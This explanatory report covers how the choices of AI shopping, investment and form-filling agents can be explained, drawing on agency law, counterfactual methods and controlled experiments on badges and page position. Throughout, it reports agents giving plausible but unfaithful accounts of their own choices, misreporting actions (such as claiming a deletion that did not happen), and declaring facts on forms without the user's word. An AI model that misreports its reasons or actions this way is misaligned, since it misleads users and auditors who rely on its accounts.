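# Explaining the decisions of AI agents that shop, invest and fill in forms for consumers

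## What these agents do, and who needs their actions explained

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes a series of actions, such as clicking, searching or paying, to reach a goal a person has set. A chatbot asked for a good washing machine replies with a list of models, while an agent given the same request can go to an online shop, pick a machine, enter the delivery address and pay. Agents now choose and buy products, propose or place investments, and fill in forms for consumers. In each case, the agent makes choices for the consumer, who mostly does not watch it make them.

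Explaining one of those choices can mean telling someone what the agent did, why it did so, or whether the user had authorised it. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others unanswered. For example, a bank statement shows that £429 went to an electrical retailer, but not why the agent chose that retailer or whether the user had agreed to the purchase.

Shopping agents developed quickly in 2026. In March the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, reported in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that the public mostly met agents in narrow roles, such as early shopping agents that could search, compare and start simple actions once the user confirmed. On 28 September Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, opened its checkout to agents working inside a shopper's browser. These agents could already search a store and fill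 a cart. They can now also enter a discount code, change the address or delivery method, and submit the order once the shopper approves, according to McSaveney's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026). By the end of November *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live data from the fraud-prevention company Forter, listed Meta's Muse, ChatGPT and Grok among the agents that handle a purchase from finding the product to paying for it. Some shops, such as Amazon, block outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

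The sums agents spend are still tiny. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders on its network as in the 2025 peak season, mostly because the 2025 number was close to zero. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. For household finance, the CMA could offer only a hypothetical example, a service that watches a customer's spending, looks for better deals on insurance and broadband, and switches provider within limits the customer has set.

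### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness gives the model the user's request and the current web page. The model reasons about them and writes an action, such as "click the third listing". The harness carries out the click and gives the model the resulting page. This cycle of observing, reasoning and acting repeats until the task is finished, without a person directing each step.

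One complete run of this loop is a trajectory. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write it as a sequence:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ)

Here s is the agent's internal state at a given step (its plan and what it has noted so far), a is the action it takes, and o is the observation that comes back. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) uses a slightly different formalism, which counts reasoning steps as actions and makes each action depend on the whole history up to that point, Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). The first observation, o₀, is the user's request or the developer's standing instructions. In this formalism, anything the agent has read or done so far, including a shop's marketing text, is a possible cause of what it does next.

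The cause of a bad purchase can therefore lie many steps before the purchase. If an agent takes "Friday" to mean Friday of next week, every later step may be sensible and the order will still arrive a week late. Chaduvula and colleagues found a similar problem in an agent's runs on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53% of the failed runs, against 19% of the successful ones. The sample is small and another language model marked the runs, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but the finding fits the way the loop works.

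### A washing machine by Friday

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a washing machine under £450 that can be delivered by Friday, and to buy it. The agent compares eight listings, picks a £429 model that the shop has labelled "Overall Pick", fills in the address form and pays. It makes at least five decisions between the user's request and the confirmation message the user sees.

| Decision | What the agent did | What it passed over |
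|---|---|---|
| Which shop | Searched one large marketplace | Two electrical retailers with their own sites |
| Which filter | Set a ceiling of £450 and kept the shop's default order | Sorting by energy use or customer rating |
| Which listing | Chose the £429 "Overall Pick" | Seven other machines, one of them £40 cheaper |
| Which delivery option | Took free delivery on Friday | A paid slot on Thursday |
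| Which box ticked | Declared that the delivery crew would have clear access | Stopping to ask the user |

Not every step belongs in such a table. Typing the postcode, for example, is hardly a decision unless the user has two addresses on file. Users may also ask about the wrong decision. A user who asks "why this machine?" is thinking of the listing, but a retailer the agent never visited may have had a better machine, in which case the result depended mostly on the agent's choice of shop.

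Investing differs from shopping in two ways. First, the user knows by Friday evening whether the washing machine came and what it cost, but an investment may take years to turn out well or badly. Luck also affects the result so much that it is poor evidence of whether the decision was sound, so an explanation has to cover what the agent knew when it chose. Second, investment advice generally has to fit the client's circumstances, aims and tolerance of risk, a legal requirement known as suitability. A shop selling washing machines owes its customers little of the kind. An explanation of an investment therefore has to cover the client as well as the product. Low fees, for example, are not enough to justify choosing a fund for a client who needs the money back in the spring.

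The problem with forms is that the agent makes statements in the user's name. The box about clear access is a minor example, since the user never mentioned access and may live up three flights of narrow stairs. On an insurance application, answering without the user's word can be expensive. An agent that finds no record of earlier claims in the user's email might enter "none", and the insurer will treat that as the applicant's own declaration. An explanation here needs to show where each answer came from: the user's instructions, a document, or a guess.

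### Who asks, and what for

A user about to approve a purchase has only a few seconds, but can still change any part of it. Shopify's checkout lets an agent place an order only after the buyer confirms it (Southern, 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*), so anything the buyer needs to know must appear at or before that confirmation. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that an agent should set out its planned steps before it starts, when a misread request is still easy to correct. They also complain that ChatGPT's agent mode displays more steps than anyone could review, which may discourage users from checking at all. Their position paper reports no experiment, but the complaint seems fair. For the washing machine, something like "£429, arrives Friday; I assumed clear access; one model was £40 cheaper" would probably help the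 buyer more than forty screenshots.

Sometimes the user won't be there when the agent pays. AP2, an open protocol for payments made by agents, covers instructions such as buying a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. It requires the agent to first restate its understanding of what to buy, which the user approves before leaving it to act. The user therefore gets the explanation before the agent has found a particular item to buy.

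After a mistake, the user instead wants to know where things went wrong and whom to contact about it. If the machine arrives on Monday, the user's request may have been vague, the agent may have misread the page, or the seller may have promised a date it could not meet. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Fortune (2026) published a design that gives the user a plain-language receipt. The sample receipt lists the agent's search of three stores and its attempt to check out, followed by this explanation: "The purchase was blocked because buying was not authorized." It shows what happened and whether the user had allowed it, but not why the agent searched those three stores.

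Sellers and banks mostly don't care why an agent bought something. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, points out that users delegate in loose terms, so a buyer who regrets a purchase can plausibly argue that the agent exceeded its authority. Proof of what the user agreed to settles such a dispute. PayPal tells sellers in its guidance that it does not assess the AI's intent or behaviour, and looks instead at whether the account holder authorised the payment and whether the goods arrived. A bank handling a complaint about the £429 machine would want to see the user's agreement to a purchase under £450, and would not need to know whether the badge swayed the agent.

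An auditor may need an agent's actions explained. Here an auditor means anyone who must check an agent's conduct afterwards, such as a compliance officer, a regulator or a court. Part of the work is reconstructing single cases. The *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) presents a case study of a model that blocks suspicious payments, in which compliance officers and regulators rely on tamper-evident logs to recover the reasoning behind any one blocked payment. But some faults only show up across many runs. The CMA lists hidden incentives and biased recommendations among the risks of its imagined shopping agent. If an agent favours shops that pay its maker a commission, each purchase can look reasonable on its own, and the pattern appears only when someone compares a few thousand of them.

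An explanation written for one of these readers will often fail another. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points to a conflict between the rigorous documentation that regulators and auditors may demand and the simplicity that end users want. The practical answer is to keep one detailed record and use it to write a different explanation for each group of readers. This works only if the record is sound and the explanations are faithful to it.

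### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces its reader, without being faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing the two, which they thought was dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account of how the model arrived at it. They suggest that a persuasive but wrong account may be the worst case, since an unconvincing one would at least have made the judge cautious.

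The judge also cannot detect the problem by reading more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights words in the text it has assessed. When its answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. People using this system would make better decisions because they would distrust answers explained by punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

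For this reason, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates an explanation's utility, meaning whether it helps readers do what they set out to do, from its faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose rather than require it to be perfectly faithful.

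Agents can easily give explanations that are persuasive but wrong. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models makes the models' explanations of their own answers plausible by default, but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. Suppose an agent tells the user it chose the £429 washing machine for its price, good reviews and Friday delivery, when it would have taken whichever listing carried the badge. Badges and list position can both sway such choices. Even if everything the agent said about the machine is true, it has given the wrong reason for its decision. The user can check the price and the reviews, but nothing on the product page would reveal the error.

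### Three records of the same run

Evidence about an agent's decision comes mainly from three records. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The self-report is the agent's account of what it did and why, usually given in a summary at the end. The action log lists the agent's actions and their results, and the surrounding software writes it rather than the model.

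For the washing machine, the agent's chain of thought might read, "Third result has the Overall Pick badge, £429, Friday. Go with that." In its self-report, the agent might tell the user that the machine had the best balance of price, reviews and energy rating. The action log might show that the agent clicked on the third listing without ever loading a page that gave an energy rating. Comparing the three shows two problems that a user who saw only the self-report would not suspect: it leaves out the badge, and the energy rating cannot have come from anything the agent read during the run.

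The chain of thought may not be the true account of a decision, even if it came first. Chaduvula and colleagues count it, too, as self-reported. It can diverge from what actually drove the behaviour, and they trust it more when each stated intention matches a logged action and its result. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play strategic games with hidden information and found systematic mismatches between what the agents stated, what they believed about their opponents and what they then did. Shopping differs from these games, but there is no obvious reason the mismatches would disappear when agents shop.

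Log files often mix the model's words with everything else. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) therefore separate what the agent wrote from what its environment returned. They then break the user's goal into requirements and check each against the evidence. They label a requirement "ungrounded" if the agent treats it as met but nothing in the record supports that. For example, if a user asks for delivery by Friday and the agent pays although no page gave a delivery date, that requirement is ungrounded, even if the agent's closing summary sounds confident.

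Even with a clean log, it is easier to refute an agent's stated reason than to confirm it. If the energy rating never loaded during the run, the agent did not get it from the shop. But the price, the reviews and the badge were all on the same page, and the log shows the same click whichever of them prompted it.

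## Theory: what counts as explaining a decision made on someone's behalf

Before anyone can check an agent's stated reason for buying the £429 washing machine, they have to decide what would count as the reason. Philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers have worked on this question, mostly before AI agents existed. They disagree about what an explanation has to contain, and their differences affect what the user finds out.

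### Why this machine and not that one

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed research on how people explain things to each other. Its main finding is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened rather than Q, the outcome they expected. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. A good answer names a difference between the two.

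People often don't state the foil, and an answer that suits one foil can be useless for another. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door "because she was hot", which explains why she didn't leave it shut but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since heat is a reason to do either. Similarly, an agent's answer that "It arrives on Friday" doesn't explain why it bought the £429 machine instead of the £389 one if both could arrive on Friday.

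Lipton argued that contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil), are easier to answer than plain ones because the answer can leave out everything the fact and the foil have in common. He also thought they only make sense when the two have largely similar histories. Two listings on the same results page meet that condition, but a listing the agent chose and a product at a retailer it never visited do not.

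If the user only asks "why this one?", the agent has to guess the foil, which is the alternative the user has in mind. Using "not this one" as the foil doesn't help, because the answer would then have to list every cause, as Lipton showed. Miller suggests working out what the person would have thought normal. For a shopper, the cheapest machine that meets the request seems a sensible guess. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions have no foil and simply ask how something came about. An auditor reconstructing a run may well be asking a question of this kind.

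Miller also distinguishes explaining from displaying causes. People expect one or two relevant causes, and if they are shown the whole causal chain, they have to find the explanation themselves. By that standard, a replay of every page the agent loaded contains material for an explanation but does not itself explain the decision.

### The smallest change that would have flipped the choice

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to compute counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change in the facts that would have changed a decision. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan, but would have got it with an income of £45,000. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that such an explanation is also contrastive, because it identifies what would have produced the other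 outcome. The applicant learns nothing about the model's inner workings, which Wachter and colleagues consider an advantage, since few people could follow a description of a network with millions of parameters.

They find the counterfactual by solving:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the set of facts as they were, such as a machine's price and rating.
- x′ is the altered set of facts that the search is looking for.
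- f is the decision model, which stays fixed during the search.
- y′ is the output that would mean a different decision.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real facts and the altered ones.
- λ sets how heavily the search penalises missing y′. In practice, the search starts again with a larger λ until it gets close enough.

For the distance, they suggest adding up the change in each feature k after dividing it by that feature's usual spread:

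d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median gap between a feature's values and their median. Dividing by it puts features measured in pounds and stars on a common scale. Measuring distance as a sum of absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose an agent compares two washing machines by a simple rule. It gives 10 points per star of customer rating, takes off 1 point per £10 of price, and adds 5 points for the shop's badge. (A real agent has no such tidy rule.)

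| Machine | Rating | Price | Badge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £429 | 4.4 stars: +44 | −42.9 | +5 | 6.1 |
| £389 | 4.3 stars: +43 | −38.9 | 0 | 4.1 |

The £429 machine leads by 2 points. Let f be that lead and y′ be 0, the point where the machines tie. Raising the price by £20 removes the lead. If prices on the results page have a MAD of £25, that change has a distance of 20/25 = 0.8. Cutting the rating by 0.2 stars would also produce a tie, but if ratings have a MAD of 0.1, the distance is 2. The price change has the smaller distance, so the explanation is "If this machine had cost more than £449, the agent would have bought the £389 one."

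The example also shows why λ has to grow. With λ at 0.1, leaving the price at £429 gives a penalty of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, which is less than the 0.8 penalty for moving to £449, so the search stays at £429. With λ at 10 it reaches £448.80, and larger values bring it closer to £449.

The statement about £449 is true, but the most interesting fact about the purchase is that the £429 machine would have lost by 3 points without the badge. The formula can't produce this explanation because only one of the eight listings has the badge, so the badge's MAD is zero and calculating the distance means dividing by zero. Someone has to decide by hand how big a change removing the badge is. The explanation is based on the badge if they set it at 0.5 and on the price if they set it at 5.

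Wachter and colleagues found in their own experiment that the choice of distance measure changed the explanation. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race, then looked for the smallest changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. For one student, the counterfactual found with a simple distance measure lowered the earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. The one found with the MAD measure kept the grades the same and lowered the exam score from 39 to 34. For both black students, the MAD counterfactual included changing their race to white, while those for the white students never included race. The researchers warn that an attribute's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. Likewise, a counterfactual that leaves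 out a badge does not show that the badge had no effect on the decision.

Many counterfactuals can therefore fit one decision, and whoever chooses among them has power over the user. A company that earns money from badged products has a motive to give the counterfactual about price rather than the one about the badge. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, but this helps only if someone other than the company has a say in choosing them.

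A counterfactual can also be true but useless. A loan model's inputs describe the applicant, who may be able to earn more, whereas most of a shopping agent's inputs describe the shop's goods, whose prices the shopper can't change. The shopper would learn more from a counterfactual about the request, such as "If you had set the limit at £400, the agent would have bought the £389 machine." But people also want explanations so that they can contest a decision, and for that a counterfactual can be useful even if it concerns something they can't change. A user who learns that the agent would have bought the cheaper machine if the seller had paid no commission has good grounds for a complaint.

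The method was tested on networks with three and eight inputs, which are much simpler than a shopping agent that reads whole web pages. With images, this kind of search tends to produce pictures slightly unlike any real one, and the researchers wanted more work done before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images. Web pages probably raise the same problem. For example, the search might find that deleting a comma from a product description would have changed the agent's choice, which would be accurate but tell the user almost nothing.

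### Cause, justification and account

An agent that spends someone's money may have a duty to tell that person three things that are easy to confuse: what caused its choice, what justifies that choice, and what it did with their money and authority.

Miller describes a formal definition of cause by computer scientists Halpern and Pearl. Roughly, a factor caused an outcome if both occurred, if the outcome would not have occurred had the factor been different, and if the stated cause includes nothing irrelevant. The badge passes this test in the example above. But removing a factor to see what changes can miss a cause if another factor would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the agent buys the machine with the badge, or the top listing if no machine has a badge. If the £429 machine has the badge and is also the top listing, the agent would still buy it without the badge, even though the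 badge caused the purchase.

A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but need not describe how it was made. The £429 machine's price, reviews and delivery date justify buying it even if the agent chose it because of its badge. This may be all the user needs to decide whether to keep the machine. It is a poor guide to whether the agent should do the shopping next time, because an agent that chooses by badge will eventually buy a bad machine.

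An account records what the agent paid and to whom, what it agreed to in the user's name, and under what authority, but it doesn't have to include reasons. Lawyers have thought about such accounts for longer than computer scientists have, because people have long employed others to buy things for them.

### What a human agent owes, and whether software can owe it

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. US courts and legislatures widely treat the Restatement (Third) of Agency as an authoritative summary of the rules. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority for an act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. An instruction to buy a machine for under £450 plainly covers paying £429,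 but much less clearly covers declaring that the delivery crew will have unobstructed access.

Section 8.11, as quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts it knows or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. If there is a dispute, the agent has to show that it disclosed enough. Section 8.12 adds a duty to "keep and render accounts". A Hawaii power-of-attorney statute (Hawaii State Legislature) similarly requires a record of all receipts, disbursements and transactions made for the principal. A vague summary doesn't satisfy the duty to account. According to the Law Gazette, an agent whose account is inadequate must produce a proper one or leave the old one open to challenge, and mixing several clients' records in one system is no excuse.

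A person buying the washing machine for the user would have to report the £429 payment, the retailer, the delivery terms and the declaration about access. The buyer could not take a commission from the seller unless the user agreed to it after hearing the material facts. Under section 8.11, the buyer would probably also have to mention the £389 machine, since most people would want to know about it.

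These duties do not bind software directly. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent in law and is, "at present", an instrument of the person using it. Scholars disagree about whether that should remain the rule. Kolt lists Chopra, White and Scherer among its critics, and Bellia and Bayern among its supporters. He uses agency law to think about AI agents without asking whether it applies to them. He also notes that section 8.11 is difficult to apply to AI agents because it depends on what the agent "knows", and there is no settled way to establish what an AI agent knows.

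*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, goes further and argues that AI agents cannot meet the duty of disclosure. Models judge their own confidence badly, and their stated reasoning can leave out what drove the answer. Agents can also be wrong about what they have done. In one case the paper cites, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, when it had removed them from a file but they were still in the text of the session.

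This is a serious objection to relying on section 8.11, but a much weaker one to section 8.12, which the paper mentions only in a footnote, because recording a payment in the action log doesn't require insight into a model's reasoning. However, the deletion case suggests that the model shouldn't write the account.

Scholars who want to extend the duties mostly propose placing them on companies. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, places duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on the business that offers the system to users. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Christina Lee, who calls developers "shadow principals" because they influence the agent but fall outside agency law's categories. She would rework the existing duties to cover them. Holding a company responsible seems more workable than holding software responsible, if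 only because software has no money to pay compensation.

The shop has an interest here too. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that agency law also protects third parties, through rules that depend on what they know about the relationship between principal and agent. The shop selling the washing machine, for example, needs to know whether the agent could commit the user to paying £429.

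### Explanations that help and explanations that sell

Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, have long asked what explanations are for. *What Did I Say Again?* (Schott, Hienert and Papenmeier, 2024) lists seven aims for explanations set out by the researcher Nava Tintarev. The examples below apply them to the washing machine.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | Example |
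|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "I gave extra weight to the shop's badge." |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | "I assumed clear access. Change this?" |
| Trustworthiness | Increase users' confidence in the system | "I compared eight machines." |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "Another machine costs £40 less." |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "This is the shop's Overall Pick." |
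| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "£429, arrives Friday, within budget." |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | A short, friendly summary |

When the agent has chosen badly, an explanation can be persuasive without being effective. Suppose an agent recommends the same machine to 100 users, and it suits 60 of them. An explanation that gets 95 users to buy is very persuasive, but at least 35 of them have bought the wrong machine. An explanation that mentions the cheaper alternative might get only the 60 users it suits to buy. It would be far more effective, but a company paid per sale would earn less from it.

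Schott and colleagues' own study shows how easily the aims blend. They had 135 people use a shopping assistant for laptops. One group saw no explanation, another saw the relevant product details highlighted, and a third also saw sentences linking their words to the search. For example, the assistant told users who asked for something small and portable that it had therefore searched for screens of 15 inches or less. Highlighting and sentences together significantly increased how transparent people found the assistant. The researchers also predicted that these explanations would make people more likely to buy. That does no harm if the laptop suits the buyer, but a shop that measured only purchases could not tell when the laptop was unsuitable.

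Miller writes that if the aim is to build trust, an explanation that is less likely to be true but more convincing might be better. This is hard to defend when the agent is spending the consumer's money.

### The case for judging outcomes instead

Perhaps consumers would be better off if nobody demanded explanations. If a purchase arrives late, a user who gets a full refund and free collection has little need to know why. A regulator could give an agent a thousand shopping tasks with known best answers, and penalise its maker if the agent too often chose sellers who pay commission. Wachter and colleagues, who want explanations for every automated decision, concede that large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to find systematic bias. They also cite a study in which algorithms that relied mainly on features people considered fair were less accurate and slightly more racist,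 so a reason that sounds acceptable is weak evidence of a good result.

Disclosure may also be a poor remedy. Forkast reports that *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford brief by Smith, Wu and King published in August 2026, argues that disclosure fails to protect consumers because they often can't see an agent's conflicts of interest. The brief would require developers and deployers to make agents act solely in the user's interest. Cheong and colleagues suggest other measures that require little of consumers, such as strict liability for certain harms and shifting the burden of proof to whoever controls the evidence.

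A system based on outcomes still needs an account of what the agent did, far more than it needs the agent's reasons. Cheong and colleagues point out that the same harmful result could come from poor testing, from knowingly exposing users to a risk, or from a deliberate trade-off to prevent something worse. Outsiders can't tell which without logs and the developer's instructions to the agent. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but someone must still establish that the agent, not the user's own request, caused the loss.

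Refunds also help only people who know that something went wrong. A user who paid £40 too much and never saw the £389 listing won't ask for one. Mass testing could show that the agent overpays on average, but it wouldn't get anyone their money back. Testing also needs an agreed right answer, which is easy to define for "the cheapest machine that arrives by Friday" and much harder for someone who would pay extra for a quiet one.

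Good average results can also hide a loss of control. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compared the histories of ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters. Spam filtering made inboxes much better, but people's organised capacity to challenge how it was governed collapsed. Shopping agents could likewise find better deals on average while users lose any say over which shops the agents visit, and a test of purchase quality would not detect that loss. Four case histories can't establish that this will happen, and the researchers acknowledge that better classifiers are a natural explanation for the change in spam filtering.

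The argument for focusing on outcomes is mostly right for a cheap purchase that the buyer can judge quickly and return, because a refund and regular testing are more useful than a paragraph of reasons. It is much weaker when an agent wrongly enters "none" under earlier claims on an insurance form. The applicant may not discover the mistake until the insurer refuses to pay years later, and will then need to show where the answer came from.

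## Controlled experiments on what drives an agent's choices

An outsider can find out what influences a shopping agent's choices without asking it or seeing inside the model. The experimenter changes one thing on the page, such as the badge on a washing machine's listing, then runs the agent again and checks whether it still buys the same machine. After thousands of such runs, the experimenter can estimate how much each feature of a listing affects the agent's choices.

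The changes have to be random. In a real shop, badges may well go to products with good reviews and fair prices, so an agent that keeps buying badged products may just be buying good ones. If the experimenter assigns badges at random, the badged products are on average no better than the rest, and any extra sales must come from the badge. The method works even on agents whose makers disclose nothing, because it needs only the page the agent saw and the choice it made.

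### Eight listings and a random badge

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built ACES, a mock online shop paired with an agent that reads the page from a screenshot. The page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers took real Amazon listings in eight categories, including washing machines, and generated 500 versions of the page for each category. Every version differed at random in several ways:

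- **Position:** they shuffled the eight products.
- **Badges:** they put "Sponsored" on one to four listings, "Overall Pick" on one of the others, and a low-stock warning on another.
- **Price:** they multiplied each price by a random factor, which for about two-thirds of listings lay between 0.74 and 1.35.
- **Reviews:** they changed both the average rating and the number of reviews.

The agent had instructions to shop for someone with no particular requirements and to pick one product a typical person would like. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made nearly 4,000 choices.

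To get from choices to causes, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices among several options. It treats the agent as if it gave each listing a score, called its utility, and bought the listing with the highest one. The utility of product j on page i is:

Uᵢⱼ = β_pos · xᵢⱼ + Σ β_tag · tagᵢⱼ + β_price · ln(priceᵢⱼ) + β_rating · ratingᵢⱼ + β_reviews · ln(reviewsᵢⱼ) + θⱼ + εᵢⱼ

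- xᵢⱼ records the row and column where the product appeared.
- tagᵢⱼ is 1 if the product had a given badge and 0 if it did not, and the sum runs over the three badges.
- Each β is a coefficient, which the fitting procedure estimates. It measures how much that feature adds to the utility.
- θⱼ covers everything fixed about the product, such as its brand.
- εᵢⱼ is random noise.

If Vᵢⱼ is the utility without the noise, the chance that the agent buys product j is:

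P(j) = exp(Vᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vᵢₖ), with the sum running over all eight products

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient on the "Overall Pick" badge was 1.060, which means the badge multiplies a listing's odds of being bought by exp(1.060) = 2.89. If a listing without the badge has a 10% chance of being bought, its odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111. Adding the badge raises the odds to 0.321, which is a probability of 0.321/1.321 = 24.3%, more than double the original chance.

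The model's coefficients also give the price rise that would cancel out the badge's effect. The coefficient on the logarithm of price was −1.623. If the seller multiplies the price by m, the two effects cancel when 1.060 − 1.623 × ln(m) = 0, so m = exp(1.060/1.623) = 1.92, a price rise of about 92%. By this estimate, Claude Sonnet 4 would be as likely to choose a machine with the badge at £824 as the same machine without it at £429.

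| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from bottom row to top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Gains "Overall Pick" | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Number of reviews doubles | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Gains "Sponsored" | −8% | −14% | −11% |

*Price change that would cancel out each change to the listing, according to Allouah and colleagues.*

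The £824 figure is probably too precise. The researchers raised the price by as much as 92% for only one or two listings in a hundred, so the estimate depends heavily on assuming that every percentage point of price matters equally. The direction of the effect is much more certain. All three models were more likely to choose products labelled "Overall Pick" and less likely to choose those labelled "Sponsored". Because the researchers assigned both labels at random, product quality can't explain either effect.

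The wording of a product's title can also affect an agent's choice. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category to appeal to AI buyers, without inventing any features. In three-quarters of the cases, this made no significant difference. But one rewritten mousepad title raised the product's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points.

### How stable the position effects are

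All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. A shop that wanted to promote a product to agents through its position on the page would therefore need to know which model each agent used.

Telling the agent to disregard position had only a small effect. When Allouah and colleagues did this, Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient for the top row fell from 1.250 to 1.039. They also replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of products, which is closer to how an agent would receive a shop's catalogue through a software connection. Position still affected the agents' choices, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about seven times as likely to buy a product at the top of the list as the same product at the bottom. The badge had more influence than on the web page, raising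 a 10% chance of purchase to 58%.

Adding to the prompt that the user was price sensitive had much more effect. Claude Sonnet 4 became about three times as sensitive to price, and the effect of "Overall Pick" disappeared, though the top row kept some of its advantage. A badge may therefore sway an agent mainly when the user has said little about what they want.

These tendencies can also change even when the shop stays the same. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, which favoured the top row where the preview had slightly favoured the bottom. Some products gained or lost about a quarter of all purchases in their category. In a later version of the paper, the researchers stress this instability and the agents' tendency to concentrate on a few products and ignore others entirely.

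All three models date from 2025, so their coefficients are a poor guide to the agents people use at the end of 2026. Newer work suggests that position matters less than the table implies. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that every model tested almost always chose the first listing when prices were equal. For price-sensitive models, however, the first slot was worth at most 3.2% of the price, so a small discount on another listing was enough to outweigh it. For two models whose choices depended little on price, it was worth more than 80%. This test varied only price and position, which may be why its figures for the price-sensitive models are so far below those from ACES, where the products differed in many ways at once.

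Reasoning also seems to reduce position bias. Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that position affected the final choice mostly when the model was set to low reasoning effort. Allouah and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning modes because shoppers want quick answers. An agent's maker can therefore make it more or less prone to position bias by changing a setting that the user may never see.

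### What the agents gave as their reasons

The ACES prompt asked the agent to explain its choice before making it, covering its main criteria and how each product measured up. This produced thousands of explanations that could be checked against the measured causes of the agent's choices. The researchers analysed the explanations only for a separate set of tests, in which one option was plainly best and the agent chose another.

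In one of those tests, all eight listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. Across all the models' failures, the researchers found three kinds of explanation. Some agents described the listings as identical. Others noted the best one but bought something else without saying why. The rest gave a reason for rejecting it, for example that they preferred the "standard" price or that the discount looked like a display error.

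Allouah and colleagues report no similar analysis for the main experiment, so it is unclear whether an agent that favoured the top row ever mentioned it.

### Nudges and close calls

Real shop pages contain plenty of persuasion besides badges. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on agents with ABxLab, software that edits each web page before the agent sees it. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and was told to add the better product to the cart. The researchers inserted a line such as "This product is a best seller!" under one product's title, the other's, or neither. They used ten such nudges and 50 pairs of products, and ran more than 80,000 trials across 17 models.

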